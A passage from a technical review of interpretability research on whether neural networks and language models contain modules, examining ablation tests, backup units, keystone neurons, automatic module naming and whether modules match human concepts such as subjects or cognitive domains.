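| Coherence: difference between classes | 2 of 20 |
| Coherence: excitation by one image | 15 of 20 |

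The 19 passes for importance say less than they seem to. For each group, Hod and colleagues worked out a percentile $p_i$ among its random rivals, where a low percentile means an unusually important group, and combined the $n$ groups of a network into

$$F=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

Random groups would score 0.98 on average. A group that ranks above all 19 of its comparison groups in importance contributes about 3.7, and one that ranks below all of them contributes about 0.03. So if half the groups rank above all their comparison groups and the other half rank below all of theirs, the network scores about 1.86, far above chance, even though it has as many unusually unimportant groups as unusually important ones. The average group was clearly more important than a random one in only 5 of the 20 combinations, and four of those came from a single network, VGG-16 trained on ImageNet.

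The groups did even worse on classes. In all 20 combinations, including the two that passed, removing the average group affected the classes more evenly than removing a random one. Hod and colleagues conclude that the groups share features of the input but don't specialise by class. That is plausible, and it's a good reason not to judge modules found without labels by classes alone. But the image test measures only what neurons respond to, and Lange and colleagues found that neurons that respond alike often affect the output differently. Similar responses therefore don't establish that the neurons in a group share a function.

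Near-copies of one neuron would also pass the image test easily. Hod and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence against this possibility. Grouping by correlation should find more copies than grouping by weights, yet it did not reliably give better scores. They also trained networks without dropout, which should contain fewer copies, and report that these often scored higher. But the published image-test results for these networks match the removal-test results almost digit for digit, so someone probably copied one set over the other by mistake.

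### Communities of neurons in a language model

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) took this kind of testing much further in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, running ten million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion weights. For each prompt, they estimated every neuron's influence on the predicted token by multiplying its activation by the gradient of that token's log probability. They kept the five most influential neurons in each layer, linked neurons that were selected together unusually often, and used a community-detection algorithm to group them.

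They then tested the groups, each with at most 128 neurons, on nearly nine million other prompts. A group has to pass three tests in the same set of layers. Each test uses Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the new prediction with the original.

1. Setting the group to zero must change the prediction substantially (a divergence of at least 0.7), so the group is necessary.
2. Setting all the other feed-forward neurons in those layers to zero must change it little (at most 0.2), so the group is sufficient within those layers.
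3. Setting the group to zero as well must change it substantially (at least 0.7).

Without the third test, any group would count as sufficient in layers that contribute nothing to the prediction. Seventeen neurons are influential on more than a fifth of all prompts. The second and third tests leave these neurons on if they are in the layers concerned.

For 10.3% of the new prompts, at least one group passed in at least one layer, and for 3.3% a group passed in twelve or more layers at once. These figures are still partly circular, because the method tests a group only on prompts where at least one member is among the most influential neurons. The method also tries many subsets of the group's layers, which gives each group several chances to pass.

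Comparison with random groups addresses much of this. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues swapped neurons between groups within each layer, which preserved each group's size and layers and how often each neuron appeared. They selected prompts for the shuffled groups by the same rule. The real groups covered 9.94% of prompts and the shuffled ones 2.91%. This is a demanding control because the shuffled groups contain the same influential neurons in different combinations. The shuffled groups' coverage also implies that a good part of the real groups' coverage doesn't depend on which neurons are together, perhaps because one strong neuron is sometimes enough.

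Shilov and colleagues tested one group with almost no circularity. The group has six neurons, spread over six layers, and seems to make the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". The test used 8,000 prompts that end in "an", chosen regardless of whether the group was active on them.

| What stays on in the six layers | Median divergence |
|---|---|
| Everything except the six neurons | 4.99 |
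| Only four of the always-on neurons | 3.15 |
| The six neurons and those four | 0.053 |

The six neurons can replace all 86,016 in those layers, at least on prompts of this kind. Removing six random neurons hardly changed most predictions, though with so many neurons to choose from, this is again an easy baseline to beat. Removing only the six did more damage than removing nearly all the neurons in those layers, so the damage from removing a group depends on which other neurons are still active. Perhaps the other neurons push the prediction towards words that don't fit, and the six normally counteract this. With the six removed, for example, the model's top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" changed from "essential" to "crucial".

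### What to put in a neuron's place

The simplest way to remove a neuron is to set its activation to zero, but the rest of the network may never normally receive a zero from that neuron. Suppose the data is half prose and half code, and a neuron has an activation of 10 on prose and 12 on code. A later neuron subtracts 10 from this activation to get 0 for prose and 2 for code.

| Replacement for the neuron's activation | Later neuron on prose (normally 0) | Later neuron on code (normally 2) |
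|---|---|---|
| Zero | −10 | −10 |
| Its mean over all texts, 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Its value on a random other text | 0 or 2 | 0 or 2 |
| Its value on a text of the opposite kind | 2 | 0 |

Zero ablation makes the neuron look vital, although the neuron only distinguishes two kinds of text. Most of the damage comes from the value of −10, which never occurs in normal use. Mean ablation avoids such an extreme, but it can still produce a value that never occurs, as it does here, and it can produce impossible combinations of values. For example, if exactly one of two neurons is active at any time, replacing both with their means leaves both half active.

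Replacing a neuron's activation with its activation on another input always gives it a realistic value, but that value may not fit the rest of the network, which is still processing the original input. The result also depends on which other input is used. In the example, a random text is of the same kind as the original half the time, and the replacement then changes nothing. Choosing a text of the opposite kind solves this, but then the researcher has to know which difference matters, which is close to having a label.

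If a module passes under all three kinds of ablation, the result is unlikely to come from a flaw in any one of them. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) obtained similar results with all three across 46 cognitive tasks in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. Hod and colleagues and Shilov and colleagues relied on zero ablation. Of the two tests, the sufficiency test is probably more affected by the flaws of zero ablation, since it silences tens of thousands of neurons at once.

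### Backup units

An ablation can also do too little damage because other units take over. In testing the six neurons for "an", for example, Shilov and colleagues switched off everything else in the six layers except the always-on neurons, then removed the six neurons in every possible combination on 100 prompts.

| Removed from the group | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.06 |
| Any one neuron | 0.06 to 0.07 |
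| The neurons in layers 14 and 5 | 0.65 |
| Those in layers 14, 5 and 12 | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 performs most of the group's function when it is the only one left, with a divergence of 0.68, but removing one neuron at a time would suggest that none of them matters. Shilov and colleagues compare this to redundant voting. By contrast, in a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

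Modules can also back each other up, in which case removing a whole module has little effect. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* describes models in which later layers compensate for damage to earlier ones, so an early module could look less important than it is.

Parameter decomposition deals with backups by requiring that unneeded parts be removable in every combination. Trying every combination is feasible for six neurons, which have 64 subsets, but not for 60, which have over a billion billion. An approach that takes less computation is to remove one module, see which others become more active, and then remove those too. This finds only backups that become more active after the first removal. It can miss units that were already doing the same job, so the researcher should also try removing modules in pairs, starting with those that are active on the same inputs.

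### Neurons that every task needs

A module can also fail the specificity test because of a few neurons that have little to do with its main job. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for such neurons, which it calls keystone neurons. In that paper, a "neuron" is a single row or column of any weight matrix, including in the attention layers.

They gave each model four prompts, covering general knowledge, mathematics, coding and a task in another language. They selected the neurons that were among the most active on all four, ranked them by activity, and removed more and more of them, starting with the most active, until the model failed. Because the failure helped to determine the size of the set, the interesting result is how few neurons it took. The table shows two of their models, with perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on ordinary web text in the last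 column.

| Model | Neurons off | General knowledge (MMLU) | Coding | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | none | 71.3% | 53.2% | 11.8 |
| | 90 keystone | 0% | 0% | 522 |
| | 90 random | 70.6% | 54.5% | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 82.1% | 66.9% | 15.7 |
| | 126 keystone | 0% | 0% | 19.5 |
| | 126 random | 82.4% | 65.1% | 17.2 |

Ji and colleagues describe this as a loss of all capabilities, which fits Llama better than Qwen. Random guessing would score about 25% on MMLU, so 0% probably means the model no longer produced an answer in the required format. Qwen still predicts text fairly well without its keystone neurons. Its perplexity of 19.5 corresponds to a probability of 5.1% for the correct token, compared with 6.4% before.

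In Llama, the scores also fell to zero when Ji and colleagues fixed the neurons at their mean activation or swapped each one for a random neuron from the same matrix, so zero ablation alone doesn't explain the collapse. The mean-activation result is puzzling because they also found that these neurons vary relatively little, so their means should be close to their usual values. Small or rare variations may matter a great deal, but the study doesn't establish whether they do.

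The controls don't include groups matched for activity. Neurons with large weights were a closer match than random ones, and removing them lowered the MMLU score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 75.7% to 45.2%. A better control would be neurons that are just as active on one or two of the four prompts but not on all of them. That would show whether neurons are indispensable because they are active across tasks or simply because they are highly active.

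Even so, the study reveals a risk in testing modules. A partition must assign every neuron to a module, including these neurons, and a module that receives enough of them will seem necessary for whatever inputs the researcher tries. Shilov and colleagues reduce the problem by excluding their always-on neurons from every group and leaving them on in all three tests. This weakens their claim, because the tests can show only that a group is sufficient together with those neurons.

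### What each result allows one to say

Here "more" and "less" mean relative to matched random groups on data that played no part in finding the module.

| Result | What one may say |
|---|---|
| More damage on the module's own inputs, no more elsewhere | The network needs the module specifically for those inputs |
| More damage on both | The module is important, but not specific; it may contain neurons that every task needs |
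| About the same damage on both | Removing the module gives no evidence that its units belong together |
| Less damage on both | The network can do without the module, or other units compensate |
| Little change when only the module stays on in its layers, and a large change when it goes too | The module is sufficient within those layers |

Each claim applies only to the kind of data and ablation used, and none of the results shows that every neuron in a module belongs there. Module A could produce the figures in the first example even if only five of its neurons were crucial and the other 45 were irrelevant. A further test keeps part of the module and replaces the rest with matched random neurons. If the damage is the same whichever 45 neurons are ablated with the crucial five, the original 45 don't belong in the module.

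## Whether modules match concepts people recognise

A module can pass an ablation test and still have a misleading name. Suppose a group of neurons in a language model is most active on recipes, and removing it makes the model worse at predicting their text. Someone who calls this group the cooking module is making three separate claims.

1. Its inputs look alike. Someone who read the texts that activate the module most would agree that they are recipes.
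2. Its boundary matches the category. The module is active on nearly all recipes and on little else. This would be false if it were also active on chemistry protocols, or silent on recipes written as stories.
3. Its computation is the one the name describes. The module helps the model predict which ingredients go together, for example, and doesn't just keep count of the steps in a numbered list.

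If nearly all the numbered lists in the data were recipes, a module that only counted steps could have inputs that all look like recipes, and its boundary would match the recipe category. Only a test of what the module does would show that calling it a recipe module is wrong.

### Spotting the odd one out

Bushnaq and colleagues used intruder detection to test whether the inputs that activate a subcomponent look alike. The subcomponents come from VPD, their method for splitting weights into removable pieces. A language model receives five examples, four in which the subcomponent is active and one in which it is not, and has to pick out the intruder. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The intruder is easier to spot when the other four examples have more in common.

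The result depends on when a subcomponent counts as active. When Bushnaq and colleagues ignored causal importances below 0.1, the judge did far better. The subcomponents then scored about as well as the features of transcoders trained to imitate one layer at a time, and better than the features of transcoders trained to reproduce the model's final output.

Bushnaq and colleagues defend the threshold by arguing that weak importances hardly affect the model's predictions. The threshold also doesn't seem to put the transcoders at a disadvantage, because their training rule already discards weak activations. But the good scores apply only to inputs on which the model clearly needs a subcomponent, and so does any name based on those inputs.

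Many of the subcomponents are easy to describe. In the second attention layer, one is active on the word "it", one on conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and one on newlines and end-of-text markers. Another is active on words for positions in time, such as "December" and "2002", and to a lesser extent on words for positions in space, such as "South".

A subcomponent can score highly even if it also responds to a second kind of input. Suppose 90% of its active examples are dates and 10% are closing brackets. Four examples chosen at random would all be dates 66% of the time, so most trials would look coherent. The test also can't show whether the subcomponent is inactive on many other dates, because the judge never sees those dates.

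### How an automatic name can flatter a module

Yu and colleagues' method, ULCMOD, groups neurons and texts together into modules. To name each module, they had a language model summarise texts that strongly activated it. They report that every module corresponds to an interpretable function. Modules for programming, mathematics and writing appeared whether they asked for 10, 15 or 20 modules.

It is not surprising that every module got a name, because a language model asked what some texts have in common will nearly always find an answer, even for texts chosen at random. The names would mean more if Yu and colleagues had also named some random groups and shown that a reader could tell the difference.

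The choice of data makes this problem worse, because the names partly describe the data. Every text clearly belonged to one of seven topics, so a summary of almost any fairly uniform group of texts would name a topic or subtopic.

Summaries of a module's strongest examples also leave out the rest of the collection. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 texts about code, and a module is active on 330 texts, 300 of them about code. The name "code" fits 91% of the module's texts, but the module is active on only 30% of the texts about code. A summary of its top twenty texts would make the match look excellent.

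A labeller that looks for shared meaning can also make the opposite error and miss a simple pattern of another kind. Bushnaq and colleagues found two query subcomponents that tend to be active just after the first token of a sequence, whatever the text is about. Their automatic labels did not reflect this pattern, and they acknowledge this as a shortcoming of the labelling method.

A stricter test would check whether a module's name predicts which new texts activate it. One language model would write the name, and another would use it to make the predictions. The new texts should include some that fit the name but don't activate the module, because a summary overlooks these cases. Running the same test on shuffled modules would show how accurate the predictions are when there is no real module to describe.

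Names can also lead to conclusions about computation that the evidence doesn't support. Yu and colleagues conclude from the location of each module's neurons that information retrieval requires only the lower layers, while mathematics and code require deeper ones. But the information retrieval module was named for its texts. Its neurons may only detect that a text contains a factual question, while the model retrieves the answer elsewhere.

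### Subjects and parts of speech

To test whether a boundary matches a category, a researcher needs to know how the network handles inputs on both sides of the boundary. EMO's experts are a good test case. EMO's training makes all the tokens in a document share a pool of experts, and Wang and colleagues trained a standard mixture-of-experts model on the same data for comparison.

They recorded the probability that the router gave each expert for the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents, then grouped tokens with similar probabilities into 32 clusters. Claude Code, a programming assistant built on a language model, wrote a short description of each cluster.

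EMO's clusters had descriptions such as "health, medical & wellness", "news reporting" and "film, music, TV & book reviews". The standard model's clusters included prepositions, proper names, definite articles and forms of the verb "to be". Tokens from one document mostly fell into the same cluster in EMO but were scattered over many in the standard model.

Some of this follows directly from the shared pools. Separate documents about health use similar experts, which is more interesting because nothing in the training indicates that the documents share a subject.

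Both models' experts match concepts people recognise. The standard model's experts match grammatical categories, such as prepositions, while EMO's match subjects, such as news reporting. People would probably agree more often about whether a word is a preposition than about whether a text is news reporting. Anyone who graded both models by subject alone would wrongly conclude that the standard experts had no recognisable specialities.

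The cluster descriptions have the usual weaknesses of automatically generated names. Wang and colleagues also compared the router's activations across predefined categories, using 20 million documents from WebOrganizer, which assigns each document to one of 24 domains. They averaged the activations over the documents in each domain and calculated the cosine similarity between domains. In the standard model, the similarity was above 0.6 for most pairs. In EMO, the domains were much more distinct, with similarities below 0.4, especially in the later layers. Related domains were more similar than unrelated ones.

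Low similarity shows how strongly the experts separate the domains, but not which experts belong to which group. Suppose two models each have four experts and process documents from two domains. In the first model, the average routing probabilities are (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) for one domain and (0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3) for the other. In the second, they are (0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.45, 0.45). The similarity is 0.92 in the first model and 0.22 in the second, even though each domain's two most-used experts are the same in both models. A more direct test would be to cluster the documents by their routing and calculate the adjusted Rand index between those clusters and the 24 domains.

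Yu and colleagues' topic classifier doesn't test module boundaries either. It used all the modules together, so it could have succeeded even if no single module matched a topic.

### Lobes of sparse-autoencoder features

An earlier study looked for large-scale groups among learned features instead of neurons or experts. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, used the features of a sparse autoencoder. If $x$ is the list of activations at one position in a text, the autoencoder approximates it by

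$$\hat x=b+\sum_i f_i d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the fixed direction of feature $i$, $b$ is a constant, and $f_i$ is the strength of the feature at that position. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat x$ plus a penalty on the number of features with a strength other than zero. Each feature therefore has a direction, and it also has a set of texts on which it is active. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether features that are active on the same texts also point in similar directions.

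They ran 50,000 documents from the Pile through Gemma-2-2b, a language model with about two billion weights. The autoencoder had about 16,000 features, of which 41 were active at a typical position. Two features co-occurred if both were active, with a strength above 1, somewhere in the same block of 256 tokens. Li and colleagues tried five measures of co-occurrence. The one that predicted the features' directions best was the phi coefficient:

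$$\phi=\frac{m_{11}m_{00}-m_{10}m_{01}}{\sqrt{(m_{11}+m_{10})(m_{01}+m_{00})(m_{11}+m_{01})(m_{10}+m_{00})}}$$

Here $m_{11}$ is the number of blocks in which both features are active, $m_{00}$ the number in which neither is, and $m_{10}$ and $m_{01}$ the numbers in which only one is. Two features that are each active in 100 of 1,000 blocks would share 10 blocks by chance, which gives a $\phi$ of 0. If they share 50, $\phi$ is 0.44.

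Spectral clustering on these values divided the features into groups that Li and colleagues call lobes, by analogy with the brain. With two lobes, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split into a lobe for short messages and dialogue and a lobe for scientific papers.

To test whether lobes also occupy distinct regions of the activation space, Li and colleagues clustered the features again, using only their directions, and measured how well the two groupings agreed. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above chance, based on shuffled cluster labels, and the classifier's result was 74 standard deviations above chance, based on random directions.

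These numbers rule out random geometry, but that is easy to rule out with 16,000 features, because even a slight relationship would be many standard deviations from chance. Feature splitting could explain part of the relationship, since the narrow features that replace a broad one will probably point in similar directions and appear in the same documents.

The evidence that the lobes match human categories comes from a separate experiment, because the test doesn't involve those categories. Li and colleagues ran 10,000 documents through the model and recorded which lobe had the largest share of its features active in each block of text. They compared the results with the Pile's record of where each document came from. One lobe had the largest share for most code and mathematics, another for chat and parliamentary proceedings, and the third for scientific papers. The clustering hadn't used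 these document types, so this is reasonable evidence that the boundaries roughly follow human categories. But the categories are very broad, and code differs from ordinary prose in its symbols and layout as well as its subject.

Shilov and colleagues later grouped neurons by co-occurrence, and Mayner did the same with the subcomponents of a VPD decomposition. Both studies then removed the groups from the model. The lobe study didn't remove any lobes, so it can't show what a lobe contributes to the model's predictions.

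### Whether the computation fits the name

In an August 2026 study, Han and colleagues looked at computation more directly. They chose 46 tasks from four domains that cognitive neuroscientists associate with different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They tested six language models with 24 to 123 billion weights.

Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different correct answers. In one social task, for example, "Ali gives orders to Wei" makes Ali the boss, and "Ali gets orders from Wei" makes him the subordinate. Han and colleagues scored each feed-forward neuron by

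$$(z^{\text{original}}-z^{\text{alternative}})\times\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}$$

where $z$ is the neuron's activation and $L$ is now the difference between the scores the model gives to the two answers. A neuron scores highly if it responds differently to the two prompts and that difference pushes the model towards the correct answer. For each task, Han and colleagues kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores, or between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

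The overlap between tasks, measured with the Jaccard index, averaged 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Another experiment replaced the activations of one task's top neurons, while the model did a different task, with their activations from the other prompt in the pair. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not.

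| Domain | Tasks | Overlap, same domain | Overlap, other domains | Accuracy drop, same domain | Accuracy drop, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The average drop of 25.9 points mostly reflects formal reasoning, which has so many tasks that it accounts for about two thirds of the same-domain pairs. If each domain counted equally, the average drop would be 19.1 points. The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant.

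The size of the drops also depends on which activations are used as replacements. Activations from the other prompt push the model towards the wrong answer, whereas an average activation only removes information. In Qwen2.5-32B, one of the six models, using averages reduced the same-domain drops to between 1.8 and 8.0 points. The drops in other domains also shrank, to about 0.6 points, so the same-domain drops were still larger.

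In another demonstration, Han and colleagues asked the same model how two rubber bands would differ after one had spent several days in a hot car. When they silenced the neurons most important for language, the model made grammatical errors but still got the physics right. Silencing those most important for physical reasoning led it to wrong conclusions, though its grammar stayed intact. This is a single example, and they silenced the top 5% of neurons to make the effects visible, but the errors are what one would expect from the names given to the two groups of neurons.

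VPD offers evidence on a smaller scale. One query subcomponent is active on forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and one key subcomponent is active on "it". Based on how the two interact, Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the pair detects "it" followed by such a verb. In their emoticon edit, changing the subcomponent had the effect expected from its apparent role.

### What starting from human tasks can show

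Han and colleagues also clustered the 46 tasks by how many neurons they shared. The clusters matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78. However, the analysis relied on human categories, so it falls short of what label-agnostic methods aim for. People chose the tasks and wrote or adapted them to represent particular domains, and Han and colleagues set the number of clusters to four. The algorithm also grouped tasks rather than neurons.

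The study therefore shows that the network partly reflects human categories, but not that a search without labels would find them. Tasks that mix domains, such as a physics problem that requires arithmetic, might have made the clusters less distinct. Han and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured brain activity for many of these tasks, so the domains themselves are partly hypotheses.

The domains also lack sharp boundaries in the network. An overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks in the same domain share roughly 23% of their top neurons, so most of their top neurons differ. Tasks in different domains share about 6%, compared with 0.1% for random sets of this size. When Han and colleagues used the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, the overlaps were 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. A partition would have to assign each neuron shared across domains to only one of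 them.

Han and colleagues suggest that modularity may be a general property of intelligent systems, because brains and language models develop in such different ways. That is possible, but language models learn from text written by people, so some of the similarity could come from how people write about these subjects.

Whether a module matches a recognised concept also depends on whose categories one uses. Han and colleagues put mathematics and code in one domain because both engage the same brain network. Li and colleagues' lobes also combine them, as does one of Yu and colleagues' modules when there are only five modules. But Yu and colleagues label mathematics and coding as separate topics, so the combined module would be a mismatch by those labels, though a match by Han and colleagues' domains.

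### The worry about shared vocabulary

Tasks in the same domain also use similar words. Physical tasks mention objects and materials, and social tasks mention people and feelings. Tasks could share neurons for this reason even if the model didn't use the same reasoning for them.

Han and colleagues reply with two controls. The first repeats the analysis on GPT-2 small, which can do the language tasks but not the reasoning ones. In the reasoning domains, it answered both prompts of a pair correctly only 3% to 9% of the time. Random choices would give 25%, but GPT-2 scored lower because it usually preferred the same answer to both prompts. If shared vocabulary explained the overlaps, GPT-2 should show the same four domains, but it showed mainly a division between language and everything else.

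This counts against the simplest version of the worry, but GPT-2 is hundreds of times smaller than the other models and differs from them in more than its ability to reason. It may also represent word meanings less richly. A closer comparison would use an early training checkpoint of one of the large models, from before it could do the tasks. Han and colleagues also overstate the contrast when they call GPT-2's effect an order of magnitude weaker than any large model's. Their own measure of effect size is 0.37 for GPT-2 and at least 0.68 for the large models.

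As a second control, Han and colleagues clustered the tasks by prompt similarity, using four measures, and checked how well each grouping matched the four domains.

| Basis for grouping the tasks | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|
| Shared neurons | 0.78 |
| Sentence embeddings (SBERT) | 0.39 |
| Average word vectors (GloVe) | 0.36 |
| Word counts, weighted towards rarer words | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-32B's own input vectors | 0.04 |

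Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict, whichever measure of similarity Han and colleagues used. The excess was smallest with sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a whole prompt. Similar meaning may therefore explain part of the overlap but, given these controls, is unlikely to explain all of it.

The format of the tasks is harder to rule out. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples followed by a third to complete, so some neurons could help the model copy that pattern without taking part in physical reasoning. Rewriting the physical and social tasks in each other's formats would show how much the format matters. The arithmetic results are somewhat reassuring, because the model used overlapping neurons for sums written in digits and in words.

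### Modules that match no known concept

Some parts of a network have a clear function but no obvious name. In the clock-arithmetic network described earlier, each frequency contributes to every answer. An intruder test on one of these parts would be impossible because the part is active on every sum, which leaves none to use as the intruder. Researchers could describe the parts only after working out the algorithm. VPD's position-based subcomponents are a milder case, since people have words for "near the start of the text" but wouldn't think of them from reading the examples.

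A module without a name could therefore mean that the method put the module's boundary in the wrong place, or that the network divides its work in a way people don't. The evidence supports each explanation in some cases. With VPD, some of the apparent incoherence came from the measurement, because the incoherence shrank when Bushnaq and colleagues ignored weak importances. If the penalty on frequent use is too weak, unrelated functions can also remain in one subcomponent. Golechha and colleagues suspected that their search had used the wrong level of detail.

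The case that the network is responsible is stronger for ordinary mixture-of-experts models. Wang and colleagues clustered tokens in the same way for both of their models and found subjects in EMO but not in the standard model, so the method could find subjects when the routing reflected them. They also cite *The myth of expert specialization in MoEs* (2026) for the view that apparent specialisation may largely reflect the hard-to-interpret geometry of a model's internal representations. If so, finding a convincing name for an expert could be as misleading as failing to find one.

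Repeating the search with other settings, random seeds and methods can help distinguish the two explanations. If a nameless module breaks up into parts that have clear names and can be removed separately, the original boundary was probably wrong. If it keeps reappearing, and removing it causes specific damage that removing matched random groups doesn't, it is more likely to be a real part of the network that people don't yet have a concept for. Bushnaq and colleagues mention a more basic doubt about whether networks larger than toy models have true underlying mechanisms at all.

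Han and colleagues' approach can't establish whether modules match concepts people recognise, because it starts from tasks that people have already named. A module that helped a little with all kinds of tasks would appear only as overlap between domains, and one that none of the 46 tasks required would not appear at all.
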